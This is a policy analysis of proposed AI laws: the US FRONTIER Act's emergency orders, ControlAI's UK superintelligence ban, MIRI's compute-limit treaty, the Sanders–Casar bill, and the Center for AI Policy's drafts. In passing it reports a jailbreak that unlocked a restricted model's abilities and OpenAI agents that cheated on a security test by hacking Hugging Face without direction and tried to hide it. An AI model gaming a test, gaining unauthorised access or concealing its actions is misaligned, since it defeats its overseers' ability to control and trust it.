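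The government had acted because a partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, reported a jailbreak that gave Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic called the jailbreaks "simple" and said other public models had similar weaknesses. On 26 June the department let Anthropic supply Mythos to organisations the government had approved. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had pledged to deal with the models' security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future ones.

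In announcing the decision, Lutnick said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Licensing systems require this kind of approval, but K&L Gates' *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) explains that an executive order from early June had explicitly prohibited mandatory licensing or preclearance for AI models. At the government's request, OpenAI also released its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to partners that the administration had approved at first, while objecting that this should not become "the long-term default".

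Export law suited the government because it requires little procedure. The Commerce Department can tell a single company by letter that a product needs a licence, as it did in 2022 to stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to China. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the general statute companies use to challenge federal agencies. Ghaffary and Eastland report that the letter raised legal questions about whether export controls can govern access to an AI model at all.

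In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group on AI law, used the episode to argue for a statute. He took no position on whether the order was wise, because that depended on how serious the jailbreak was. He objected that the government had been caught by surprise and improvised with "potentially legally questionable" powers, which nobody had designed for frontier AI and which gave the company no due process. He called the result a de facto licensing regime and wanted Congress to replace it with a transparent and legally sound one.

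His argument is stronger because Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon, which had moved in March to designate the company a supply-chain risk after a failed contract negotiation. The reporting doesn't show that this dispute influenced the Commerce Department, but the department gave its reasons in a private letter, so outsiders had no good way to rule that out. A published finding would have protected Anthropic from retaliation, and it would also have kept Lutnick from being suspected of it.

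### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

Bullock's list of the main provisions on catastrophic risk in the Obernolte–Trahan discussion draft includes no emergency power. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, filed six weeks after the letter to Anthropic, has one in section 8, probably in response to the episode.

Under the bill text on Rep. Trahan's website, the Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk must meet the bill's thresholds for deaths or damage and involve a model helping with a weapon in ways not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The power covers every frontier developer, including those too small to need an audit. The Secretary must consult the Under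 Secretary for AI Security but can overrule him. One way a case can reach the Secretary is through a referral from a private auditor, which is due within 72 hours.

The Secretary can start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too imminent to allow it. The order lapses after 45 days at most. A developer that wants a hearing must apply within 10 days, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of receiving the application. The order then lapses a week after the decision, unless a final order has replaced it. The Secretary can't issue another provisional order on the same facts.

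A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis. The order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time. Each order must state what would end it, and the Secretary must answer a request to lift it within 14 days. Congress receives a copy of every order within three days. The Secretary must publish final orders but doesn't have to publish provisional ones, so the public might not learn of a provisional order while it is in force.

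The finding must include a technical assessment if the Secretary has published methods for making one. This is perverse, because a Secretary who publishes no methods has less to prove. Congress could fix this by setting a deadline for publishing the methods.

A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days and can overturn an order that is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the challenge unless the court suspends it. Until a final order is issued, courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office mentions the court but omits this limit, which matters a lot to a company that could lose 45 days of sales.

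Breaking an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, or up to $450 million per violation over 45 days. A willful violation would be a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. Ten years was the minimum sentence in the 2024 draft.

Orders also cover modified versions of a model and later models trained largely on its outputs. In emergencies, this closes the distillation gap in the bill's general definition of a frontier model. But an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so someone who had already downloaded an open-weight model could keep using it.

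### Applying section 8 to Fable 5

Section 8 is also meant to be the only way any federal official, "including the President", can restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Action by any other route would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. Courts would probably take the clause seriously because, under the reasoning of the steel case, a President's power is weakest when he acts against a statute.

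The clause might still not have stopped the letter to Anthropic, because it applies only when officials act because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could describe a jailbreak as a matter of foreign access to sensitive technology, or as a risk too small to meet the bill's definition, and use export controls as before. A company would then have to persuade a court that the department had really acted because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress could close this gap by also barring the use of export controls to cut off a model's American users.

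If Lutnick had used section 8, the main dispute would have been whether Fable 5 offered help that was "not publicly available". Anthropic could have pointed to the other public models with similar weaknesses. The department could have replied that the bill excludes information only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model, which implies that a rival's chatbot doesn't count. Both readings are plausible, and the sponsors should choose one.

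The statute might not have been faster. If Anthropic had applied for a hearing on 13 June, the decision could have come as late as 13 July, two weeks after the real controls ended. But Anthropic would have seen the evidence and known what it had to fix, and the Secretary would have had to justify the order. He could also have restricted only some uses of the model, such as work on software flaws, instead of imposing a nationality rule that took the model away from everyone.

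| | Trigger | Who decides | Duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 draft | National security risk related to AI | The President; the agency's head alone for two months, by Green-Lowe's account | One year, then Congress | No special procedure in Zvi's account |
| Export-control letter, June 2026 | Foreign access to a model with a reported jailbreak | Commerce Department | Lifted after 18 days | Very little under export law |
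| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Up to 45 days | Hearing in the department; courts on constitutional claims only |
| FRONTIER Act, final order | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | 90 days, renewable without limit | District court, then appeal |

The FRONTIER Act is the best of these bills for dealing with a single company that has a single dangerous model. But it is weaker than the 2024 draft in that Congress never has to vote on an order, no matter how often the Secretary renews it. Requiring a vote after a year would combine the better parts of both.

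The Act would do less in a wider emergency. The Secretary could stop the whole industry only by issuing a separate order to each developer, with a separate finding about its models. He could not seize weights or restrict chips. If thieves stole a dangerous model, he could order the developer to stop using its own copy, but that would not stop the thieves from using the stolen one. Under the 2024 draft, the government could at least have cut off the thieves' access to American data centres.

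## Bans on superintelligence

A permit system lets a developer build a dangerous AI system if it persuades officials that its precautions are good enough, whereas under a ban, however strong its evidence, the developer would have to persuade the legislature to change the law.

A permit requirement comes close to a ban when nobody can meet its conditions. This was the case for the extremely high-concern class in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft, because nobody can yet produce the mathematical proofs of alignment that the agency was to consider. Still, a scientific breakthrough could have allowed the agency to grant permits for that class without another vote in Congress.

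Later drafters proposed outright criminal bans on superintelligence. Unlike a permit panel, which can examine the system under review, they had to describe in advance something that nobody has built.

### ControlAI's bill

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would ban superintelligence, which it defines as any AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not require comparing the system with human intelligence. This account follows the draft that ControlAI posted before the bill reached Parliament. Pinsent Masons quotes an almost identical definition from the introduced bill, though other clauses may have changed.

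A ban on finished systems alone might come too late, so most of the bill concerns precursors, things a developer would need, or would see emerging, on the way to superintelligence. The home secretary would have to list the precursors below and could add others.

| Precursor | What it covers | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power from AI chips | Designated suppliers record who uses it, how much and for what purpose |
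| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing weapons or similar technology, all without meaningful human direction | Developers take precautions against improving these skills |
| Accelerants | AI systems that carry out AI research with little human control | Nobody may intentionally pursue them |

The bill would make it a crime to work on superintelligence intentionally, or to act with reckless disregard for the risk of developing it. The offence includes "facilitating" its development, which covers any activity designed to materially improve a precursor skill. Someone accused of an intentional offence could not plead that they wanted to produce benefits, followed a voluntary safety code or did the work as part of other research.

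Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer from earlier, opens a London laboratory and trains a model to write better code. The model also becomes much better at breaking into computers unaided. Larkfield didn't intend this, so a court would have to decide whether it was reckless. The court would presume a substantial risk, because a precursor skill had improved, and then ask whether a reasonable developer would have gone ahead. If Larkfield had ignored an official precaution, such as filtering hacking material out of its training data, that would establish recklessness unless it had evidence to the contrary. If it had followed every precaution, the court would probably not find it reckless.

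The home secretary's regulations would therefore determine how much ordinary AI development remained lawful. ControlAI's bill places some limits on these regulations. The home secretary would have to give Parliament evidence that the precautions were adequate and went no further than the threats required, and would have to review that assessment at least every six months.

A laboratory could evade the rule on automated research by having an employee approve each stage without reading it. The rule treats an AI system as acting with "material autonomy" only if nobody has specified or approved its designs and methods before each material stage. For precursor skills, the bill disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", and the same words would close this loophole.

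### Penalties, inspections and the duty to negotiate

An individual who broke the ban could go to prison for life. The court could fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and would have to confiscate the model and normally order its destruction. For a developer with £20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be £2 billion, plus about £2.7 million for each day the breach continued. Employees who took part would also be guilty unless they could show that they did not intend to break the ban, could not reasonably have known about the breach and had taken all reasonable steps to avoid it. That would be hard for a junior engineer to prove, although the judge would have to consider the employee's role when sentencing.

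Inspectors could enter business premises and test AI systems themselves. They could stop the company from watching a test or keeping the detailed results, which would make it harder to train a model to pass the next one. The home secretary could also issue a suspension notice ordering a company to stop an activity, and the bill sets no maximum length for these notices. Emergency directions could apply even to a company that had broken no rule. They would last up to six months, and the home secretary could renew them any number of times after giving Parliament reasons.

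Britain could not stop superintelligence by itself, so ControlAI's bill would also require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Ministers would have to hold an international meeting on the subject in each half of the year, report annually to Parliament and plan for the possibility that someone builds superintelligence anyway. A court could check whether the government had held the meetings, but it could not make other countries agree to a ban.

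The ban itself would cover only work in the United Kingdom. It would probably apply to a London team that designed a training run on American computers, because doing a substantial part of the technical or organisational work there is enough. Google DeepMind, headquartered in London, would have the strongest reason to object or move the work abroad.

The timetable needs fixing. The act would come into force three months after royal assent, but the government would have six months to write the rules protecting whistleblowers and companies that report their own accidents. The offences could therefore apply for three months before either protection existed. The home secretary would also have no deadline for listing the precursors, so a reluctant government could leave much of the act without effect.

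### ControlAI's route to Parliament

ControlAI wrote the bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. It spent nearly two years building political support before the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an Effective Altruism Forum analysis that recommends funding the group, reports that about three full-time advisers started with no contacts in December 2024. Sixteen months later, 125 politicians had signed a statement recognising superintelligence as a security risk and calling for binding rules. Fortune (2026) reported more than 125 supporters that July.

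Sobel had already worked with the group on an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would have let ministers order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency, but the government rejected the idea. On 8 September 2026 he introduced the ban under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. He told the Commons that nobody knew how to keep superintelligent AI under human control.

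Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue a treaty. According to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The list is impressive for a small campaign, but it includes about one in twenty members of the two Houses. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

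Without government support, a bill like Sobel's has little chance because it depends on the few Fridays in each session that the Commons reserves for private members' bills. Bills introduced under the Ten Minute Rule wait behind those of MPs who won places in a ballot, and once the day's debating time runs out, a single objection blocks any bill still waiting. Private members' bills ended hanging for murder in 1965 and legalised most abortions in 1967, but the government made time for both. The Commons scheduled the second reading of Sobel's bill for 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* said it was unlikely to go much further.

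### MIRI's limits on computing power

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, limits the training of every AI model by the computing power used, so a court wouldn't have to decide whether a system is superintelligent. It would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the 2024 draft only began to require registration. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Smaller runs would be unrestricted.

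On the 1,000 chips in the earlier example, a developer would need approval for any run longer than about five and a half hours, and would reach the prohibited level after 23 days. Training DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4×10^24 FLOP, would have been illegal. People could keep using existing models, because the treaty distinguishes running a model from training one.

Verifying the treaty depends on tracking AI chips and monitoring their use. Coalition members would first locate existing chips through supply records, compulsory reporting, intelligence work, electricity use and inspections. They would then move these chips into monitored facilities. To keep new chips out of secret projects, they would track them from the few companies that make them. Monitors in the facilities would check whether chips were running old models or training new ones.

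Developers keep learning to train better models with less computation, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. They would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. The research restrictions are the hardest part to reconcile with American law, since a treaty can't override the First Amendment.

An executive council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. Countries in the treaty would use export controls, sanctions and visa bans against those that refused to join, and could disrupt a superintelligence project if necessary. The proposal acknowledges that the political will doesn't exist yet and includes a plan for reaching the full treaty in stages.

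### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. Their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. A system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity would also count.

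The summary was narrower when the sponsors unveiled the text on 23 September. According to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, which reprints their release, the system now had to exceed human performance "across most domains", not just match it, or be able to destroy or disempower humanity.

The pause would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This would put advanced AI below the level of superintelligence under a permit system much like the Center's. The department would also monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities,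 such as resisting shutdown.

The summary sets no threshold for "advanced AI", though Casar said the pause would not cover every AI system. The pause's length would depend on officials the President appoints. A President who wanted faster development could end the pause quickly by having the department issue weak rules. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes Trump telling the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence." Congress could guard against weak rules by writing minimum safety requirements into the act.

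Individuals who violated the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a court action that would force the company to dissolve, cancel its charter and stop doing business permanently.

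Dissolution would frighten investors more than any fine, but it is too harsh for a small or disputed violation of the pause, and the summary lists no lighter penalty for companies. Prosecutors may hesitate to put thousands of uninvolved employees out of work. Fines scaled to the violation, with dissolution reserved for deliberate work on superintelligence, would be easier to enforce.

### Who helped to write it

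The sponsors' summary and their 23 September release don't name an outside drafter. ControlAI's head, Miotti, writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that his group shared a draft bill with congressional offices of both parties. He also mentions the Sanders–Casar bill but doesn't claim any part in it, so the article doesn't show that Sanders's and Casar's offices used ControlAI's text.

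The wording of the bill's summary is also weak evidence. Its phrase about systems that can "easily be modified to exhibit" certain abilities also appears in the U.S. Senate text of Hawley and Blumenthal's Risk Evaluation Act, but President Biden's 2023 executive order had already used very similar wording. The two bills also use the phrase differently. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, a system must have every characteristic on a list to count as superintelligence, while under Sanders and Casar's bill, either of two characteristics would be enough.

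Endorsers are easier to identify than drafters. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, names an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer among several AI company employees who signed a statement supporting the bill, though signing it doesn't show that they helped draft the bill.

### Testing the definitions on GPT-6 Astra

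OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill. OpenAI's president said the model could qualify as artificial general intelligence, or AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). AGI usually means AI that matches human reasoning, while superintelligence surpasses it. The table applies each definition to Astra, assuming OpenAI's claim is correct.

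| Text | What counts as superintelligence | Would Astra count? |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks | No |
| Sanders and Casar, 3 September | Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | Probably yes |
| Sanders and Casar, 23 September | Exceeds humans across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Open to dispute |
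| ControlAI's bill | Could seriously damage British security by overcoming or evading the authorities | Probably not, but prosecutors could argue it |

The first Sanders–Casar definition would have banned AGI as well as superintelligence. OpenAI's president has praised his company's product in terms that come close to meeting that definition. The later definition avoids this problem, but it doesn't specify whether to compare a model with an average adult or a leading expert. A model might exceed most adults in law, chemistry and programming but still lose to specialists in all three. Astra might already be illegal if the standard is the average adult, but it probably isn't if the standard is the best expert in each field.

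ControlAI's definition has a different weakness, because it covers any system capable of causing the damage, even one that doesn't act by itself. If a hostile government used Astra to break into police computers without detection, a prosecutor could say that the model had enabled the government to "circumvent" the police. The defence would answer that the hackers caused the damage. ControlAI's earlier amendment with Sobel, the *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, dealt with this problem by defining superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously" compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability. Restoring the word "autonomously" would keep powerful tools out of the ban.

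The precursor rules would affect current models sooner than the definitions of superintelligence would. In July 2026, OpenAI agents cheated on a security test by hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They gained unauthorised access without anyone directing them, which fits ControlAI's description of a hacking skill almost exactly. If Astra is at least as capable as those agents, anyone in Britain who deliberately trained it to hack better would risk life in prison. Miotti promised that AI for defence could continue under ControlAI's draft for Congress. That promise would be harder to keep under the British bill, because its prohibitions bind the Crown and so would apply to the armed forces' own AI projects.

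Casar said his bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The agents that hacked Hugging Face tried to hide what they were doing, according to Axios. But almost any modern chatbot can also deceive someone if a user asks it to play a bluffing game, so the deception clause, read literally, would ban far more than superintelligence. The sponsors should limit it to deception that a model attempts against its operators' wishes.

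### Vague definitions and long sentences

American courts will not enforce a criminal law that fails to give people fair notice of what it forbids. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with "a serious potential risk of physical injury" because judges could not apply the phrase consistently. A ban on systems that exceed human performance "across most domains" is open to the same challenge, especially with a penalty of 20 years in prison.

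According to the Resistbot petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replies that laws routinely cover categories that need expert interpretation, and that it may be too late to act by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent. This is a good argument for a regulator, which can examine borderline systems and update its tests, but it is less convincing for a criminal court, where uncertainty is supposed to favour the accused.

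Drug law offers a way to combine the two. Federal law bans some substances that are "substantially similar" to a listed drug, and the Supreme Court, also in 2015, reasoned that requiring prosecutors to prove knowledge reduces the problem of vagueness. The Sanders–Casar bill could also reduce vagueness by having the new department publish its tests and rule on each developer's plan before training. A company that went ahead after a written warning would have little basis for claiming it had no notice.

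MIRI's numerical limit avoids most of this difficulty, but only by prohibiting many models that nobody considers superintelligent. ControlAI's draft falls between the two, because regulations would specify tests for precursor skills but a court would not have to treat the results as conclusive.

### Stopping in one country

Critics of a national ban argue that it would only let other countries overtake the one that stopped. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, had objected to a mandatory US pause without an international agreement. Trump describes AI as a race that the United States is winning.

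MIRI's own analysis partly supports this objection. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries without wider enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. They conclude that a halt must cover all countries, so they wrote a treaty.

Miotti replies that superintelligence built anywhere threatens everyone, so winning the race would not make the winner safe. He wants an American ban coupled with an international policy, starting with bilateral agreements. If superintelligence can't be controlled, his answer to the race argument is sound, but it doesn't show that stopping first would persuade China to stop. A country that had already paused would have less to offer in return for a Chinese pause, although it could more easily prove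 that it was serious.

Congress could ban superintelligence immediately, since no company has a lawful need to build something it can't control, and delay the wider pause until China accepts similar limits with inspections. That would give up the possible benefit of setting an example, but it would address the industry's strongest complaint. The Sanders–Casar bill instead starts the pause immediately and directs the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements.

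Brendan Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but declined to endorse the ban, preferring "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping. Safety groups therefore disagree partly about whether a ban or negotiations should come first.

### What a ban would give up

Supporters of the bans acknowledge that AI is useful. Casar spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, and Sobel told Parliament that AI promised vast benefits for science and medicine. Supporters argue that people can have most of these benefits from ordinary AI. Scher and colleagues are more direct about the drawbacks, accepting that their treaty would forgo beneficial abilities, hurt industry and financial markets, give up America's lead, risk leaks of sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They consider all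 this preferable to the risk of extinction.

A ban's drawbacks would come more from its precursor rules than from the prohibition of superintelligence itself. A model that finds security flaws can help a bank repair its systems or help a thief enter them, and knowledge of how proteins behave is useful for both medicine and biological weapons. ControlAI's draft partly allows for this by requiring the burden of precautions to be proportionate to the risk. But good intentions would not be a defence for a developer that deliberately improved a listed skill, so a British company training an AI system to test its clients' defences by attacking them would have to rely on prosecutors not to charge it. Exempting licensed security work would be a small change with obvious value.

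The proposed bans also differ in duration. MIRI's halt is meant to last until people can develop superintelligence safely, possibly for decades. Sanders and Casar call their ban permanent, and their summary gives the department no power to lift it even if researchers solve the problem of control. Swante Scholz, the Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill, made the more limited claim that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future". The Center's extremely high-concern class has gaps, but it is better on this point because it identifies the kind of evidence that could justify permission. The sponsors could borrow that idea and require a vote of Congress before anyone built the first such system.

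## How Capitol Hill received the Center for AI Policy's drafts

Neither of the Center for AI Policy's drafts seems to have found a sponsor in Congress. On 9 April 2024, the day the Center launched the first draft, Politico Pro reported that it had no sponsor. A member could have promised support privately later, but the Center would have had good reason to announce it. It published dozens of statements over the following year, some on subjects as minor as AI advertisements in the Super Bowl, but none with a title announcing a sponsor.

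Green-Lowe didn't claim a sponsor when he appealed for donations in May 2025, though one would have been his best evidence of progress. Kraus didn't claim one either in *AI Policy Weekly #77*, the Center's closing newsletter. He listed eight bills from members of Congress that the Center had endorsed and mentioned its own 2025 draft separately.

### Meetings with staff

The Center mainly met with congressional staff, who advise members on which bills to support. Green-Lowe and Kraus met more than 50 of them while writing the first draft, according to *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk*. At the launch, Green-Lowe told Politico Pro that the Center had held around 80 meetings and four briefings. By May 2025 he counted 406 meetings. The Center opened in June 2023, so these counts imply that its pace rose from about eight meetings a month before the launch to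 about 25 a month after it. All of these figures come from the Center.

Green-Lowe also wrote that the Center met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate for half an hour about once a quarter. The Center held 25 meetings a month, or 75 a quarter, so this could be true only if he meant a group of roughly 75 people, or somewhat more if several attended each meeting. Congress has 535 voting members, so most offices can't have met with the Center that often.

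Meetings alone are weak evidence of influence. Bloomberg Law's *AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation* (2023) reported hundreds of private meetings on AI in Washington since May of that year. Green-Lowe acknowledged that even unwelcome groups can usually get a meeting or two with junior staff, because refusing would cause offence. His stronger evidence was that legislative directors and committee lawyers met the Center repeatedly and contacted it for advice.

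By his account, one of the questions staff asked most often was what some other group thought of the Center's policy. Most offices want to support only bills with a good chance of passing, and that depends on who is for and against them. Staff also asked which part of the public the Center represented. The Center tried to answer by organising students, and in February 2025 it brought AI safety teams from 14 universities to the Capitol to demonstrate AI risks.

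Another safety advocate, who held separate meetings on the Hill, reported that many staff asked for draft legislation, preferably a short version. The Center was right that offices wanted bill text, but its plan for a whole new regulator was very different from a short text that an office could use.

Green-Lowe wrote that staff tended to respond to talk of banning or pausing superintelligence research with "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", but responded to proposals for mandatory audits with polite interest and invitations to return.

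### The language the Center says it contributed

Green-Lowe said that three congressional offices had accepted the Center's edits to their own AI bills. None of the three bills became law. His examples of such edits were giving a safety office more powers, keeping safety officials financially independent, and assigning new powers to an agency able to use them. He described the members as relatively senior but wouldn't name them because that would seriously breach Washington norms.

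Outsiders can't check Green-Lowe's claim without the offices' names, and no office seems to have confirmed it publicly. The claim is plausible, since offices often take suggestions from outside groups and seldom credit them. It is modest because all the examples concern how a government office would work, and none would put a new duty on an AI developer. Green-Lowe also didn't say the wording came from the model bill.

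The Center's public endorsements are easier to confirm. The House Science Committee listed it among the supporters of the 2024 bill for a federal AI safety centre, and Green-Lowe wrote that three other sponsors had quoted the Center in press releases. He also counted 46 appearances in the mainstream press and said that journalists had gone from portraying AI safety advocates as a billionaires' project to casting them as "heroes". Fortune (2025) quoted him as an expert on planned layoffs at the government's AI Safety Institute, which supports the claim that reporters took him seriously, but not that they saw advocates as heroes.

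### Why offices take pieces of a model bill

An office that liked the whole 2024 draft would have had trouble moving it through Congress, because several committees could have claimed jurisdiction over it. The table shows how the House would likely have divided it among committees.

| Part of the 2024 draft | House committee likely to claim it |
|---|---|
| Permits for AI developers | Energy and Commerce |
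| Tests and technical standards | Science, Space, and Technology |
| Lawsuits, crimes and court review | Judiciary |
| Special hiring and pay for the new agency | Oversight |
| Faster rules under the Congressional Review Act | Rules, with Judiciary |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Education and the Workforce |

Each committee could have held up the bill or rewritten its part. A member of the Science Committee who wanted to strengthen AI testing could more easily put the draft's hiring powers into a bill that went only to that committee. The Obernolte–Trahan package had the same problem in 2026, and its sponsors divided it up.

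Few staff would have had time to read the whole draft. Green-Lowe estimated that the average staffer has only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. An office that wanted to file the draft would have sent it to the Office of the Legislative Counsel for redrafting, so using the Center's exact words would have saved less work than it seems.

Industry opposition gave offices another reason to be cautious. Axios (2024) reported in May that Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were stepping up their visits to lawmakers. Green-Lowe put Meta's 2024 lobbying spending at $24 million, 15 times the $1.6 million a year the Center needed to operate. The Center had two lobbyists for all of Congress. A member who sponsored its draft would have had very little organised support against opposition from large companies.

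The timing was also bad. In February 2024, Axios (2024) reported that lawmakers had little time to act on AI before the election campaign took over. An adviser to Senator Maria Cantwell, who then chaired the Commerce Committee, expected a position paper from Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer within weeks. On the day the Center launched its draft, Axios (2024) reported that the Senate working group's report would probably not appear until May and that a new privacy bill was complicating the Senate's plans for technology.

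The Senate's report came out in mid-May as a "roadmap" with no bill attached. On 16 May, the Center for AI Policy complained in *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* that the roadmap had no destination, and pointed to its own draft as an alternative. The Center said its draft would create an office with the technical talent and authority to collect information about dangerous AI and prepare to intervene. It left the permits out of this description, although it had listed them first among the draft's key policies five weeks earlier.

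Senate leaders also preferred to build on existing institutions. The Center for AI Policy's *Memo* criticized a set of Senate documents for giving more work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body, instead of creating a regulator. The Center called this counterproductive because NIST is committed to voluntary standards and has no interest in regulating.

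### The narrower plan of July 2024

On 8 July 2024, in his letter to Reason, Green-Lowe was still urging Congress to pass the full draft "swiftly". Sixteen days later the Center offered Congress something much smaller. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024) contained three short proposals, which it called "consensus-driven":

- stronger cybersecurity standards for the American AI industry;
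- required emergency preparedness for current and future AI threats;
- better protection for whistleblowers, with respect for trade secrets and possibly payment for reporting risks.

The Center cited the shortened congressional calendar, the party conventions and the approaching election as its reasons. It didn't say that offices had rejected the larger draft. But it now opened its argument with deepfakes that threatened elections and helped fraudsters, which members already worried about, instead of disasters that might kill millions.

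All three proposals covered subjects from the April draft, without its permits or its new agency. The Center also kept promoting the full draft. In 2025 it published another list of three proposals, which replaced emergency preparedness with planning by frontier developers, and it wrote model text for each. Offering separate proposals was probably the better way to work with busy offices, since a member could support one without defending the other two.

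### Rewriting the draft for a Republican Congress

Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress in November 2024, so the Center's 2025 draft had to appeal to different committee chairs. This was one of Green-Lowe's reasons for turning to private auditors. He thought Republican staff were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were mostly waiting for the Trump administration's position.

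| | 2024 draft | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines a system | Panels the agency appoints | Private auditors, then a small federal office |
| Which developers | Registration above 10^24 FLOP, permits for high-concern systems | Only those spending at least $1 billion on training |
| Private lawsuits under the act | Injured people | Groups with at least $1 billion in tangible damages |
| Chip sellers | Tracking of "high performance" hardware, loosely defined | Reports from wholesalers that sell at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter |
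| Emergency powers | A national security risk related to AI | An AI system causing a catastrophe or escaping control; compensation for innocent parties |

The Center tied only the first change to politics. The others match criticisms of the 2024 draft, such as Zvi's complaints about the low threshold and the undefined hardware, but the Center didn't say it was answering any critic. The limit on lawsuits is a large concession. The neighbours who lost $500 million in the warehouse fire could have sued under the 2024 draft, but under the 2025 draft they would have had to rely on ordinary state law or hope that the federal government sued.

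The 2025 draft drew almost no response on Capitol Hill. The Center released it at the end of April and within weeks was preparing to close. In May, Green-Lowe said that if donors rescued the Center, he would, among other things, still need to make sure committee staff received and understood the text. Kraus reported that a colleague, Claudia Wilson, finished an estimate of the draft's total public and private costs in the Center's last normal week of work.

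### How the Center lost its funding

Green-Lowe wrote that raising money had been easy in 2024, when several donors gave six-figure sums after a half-hour video call. The Center grew to ten staff by January 2025, but its funding then fell by more than half. By May it had about $150,000 in cash, enough to last until the end of the month with monthly costs of about $133,000.

Eight funders had turned the Center down or not replied, including Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funds much AI safety work, and MIRI, which later published its own draft treaty. According to Green-Lowe, none offered a specific criticism. Some preferred other projects, some no longer thought politics was an effective way to promote AI safety, and some had heard from others that the Center was not a good use of money.

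A former employee later gave a less flattering explanation, saying the Center had hired too quickly, put people in the wrong jobs and lacked technical expertise. Staff had disagreed about its direction, and two founding members had left early. The former employee also blamed funders for holding advocacy to too high a standard, and estimated very roughly that less than 3% of AI safety money goes to advocacy.

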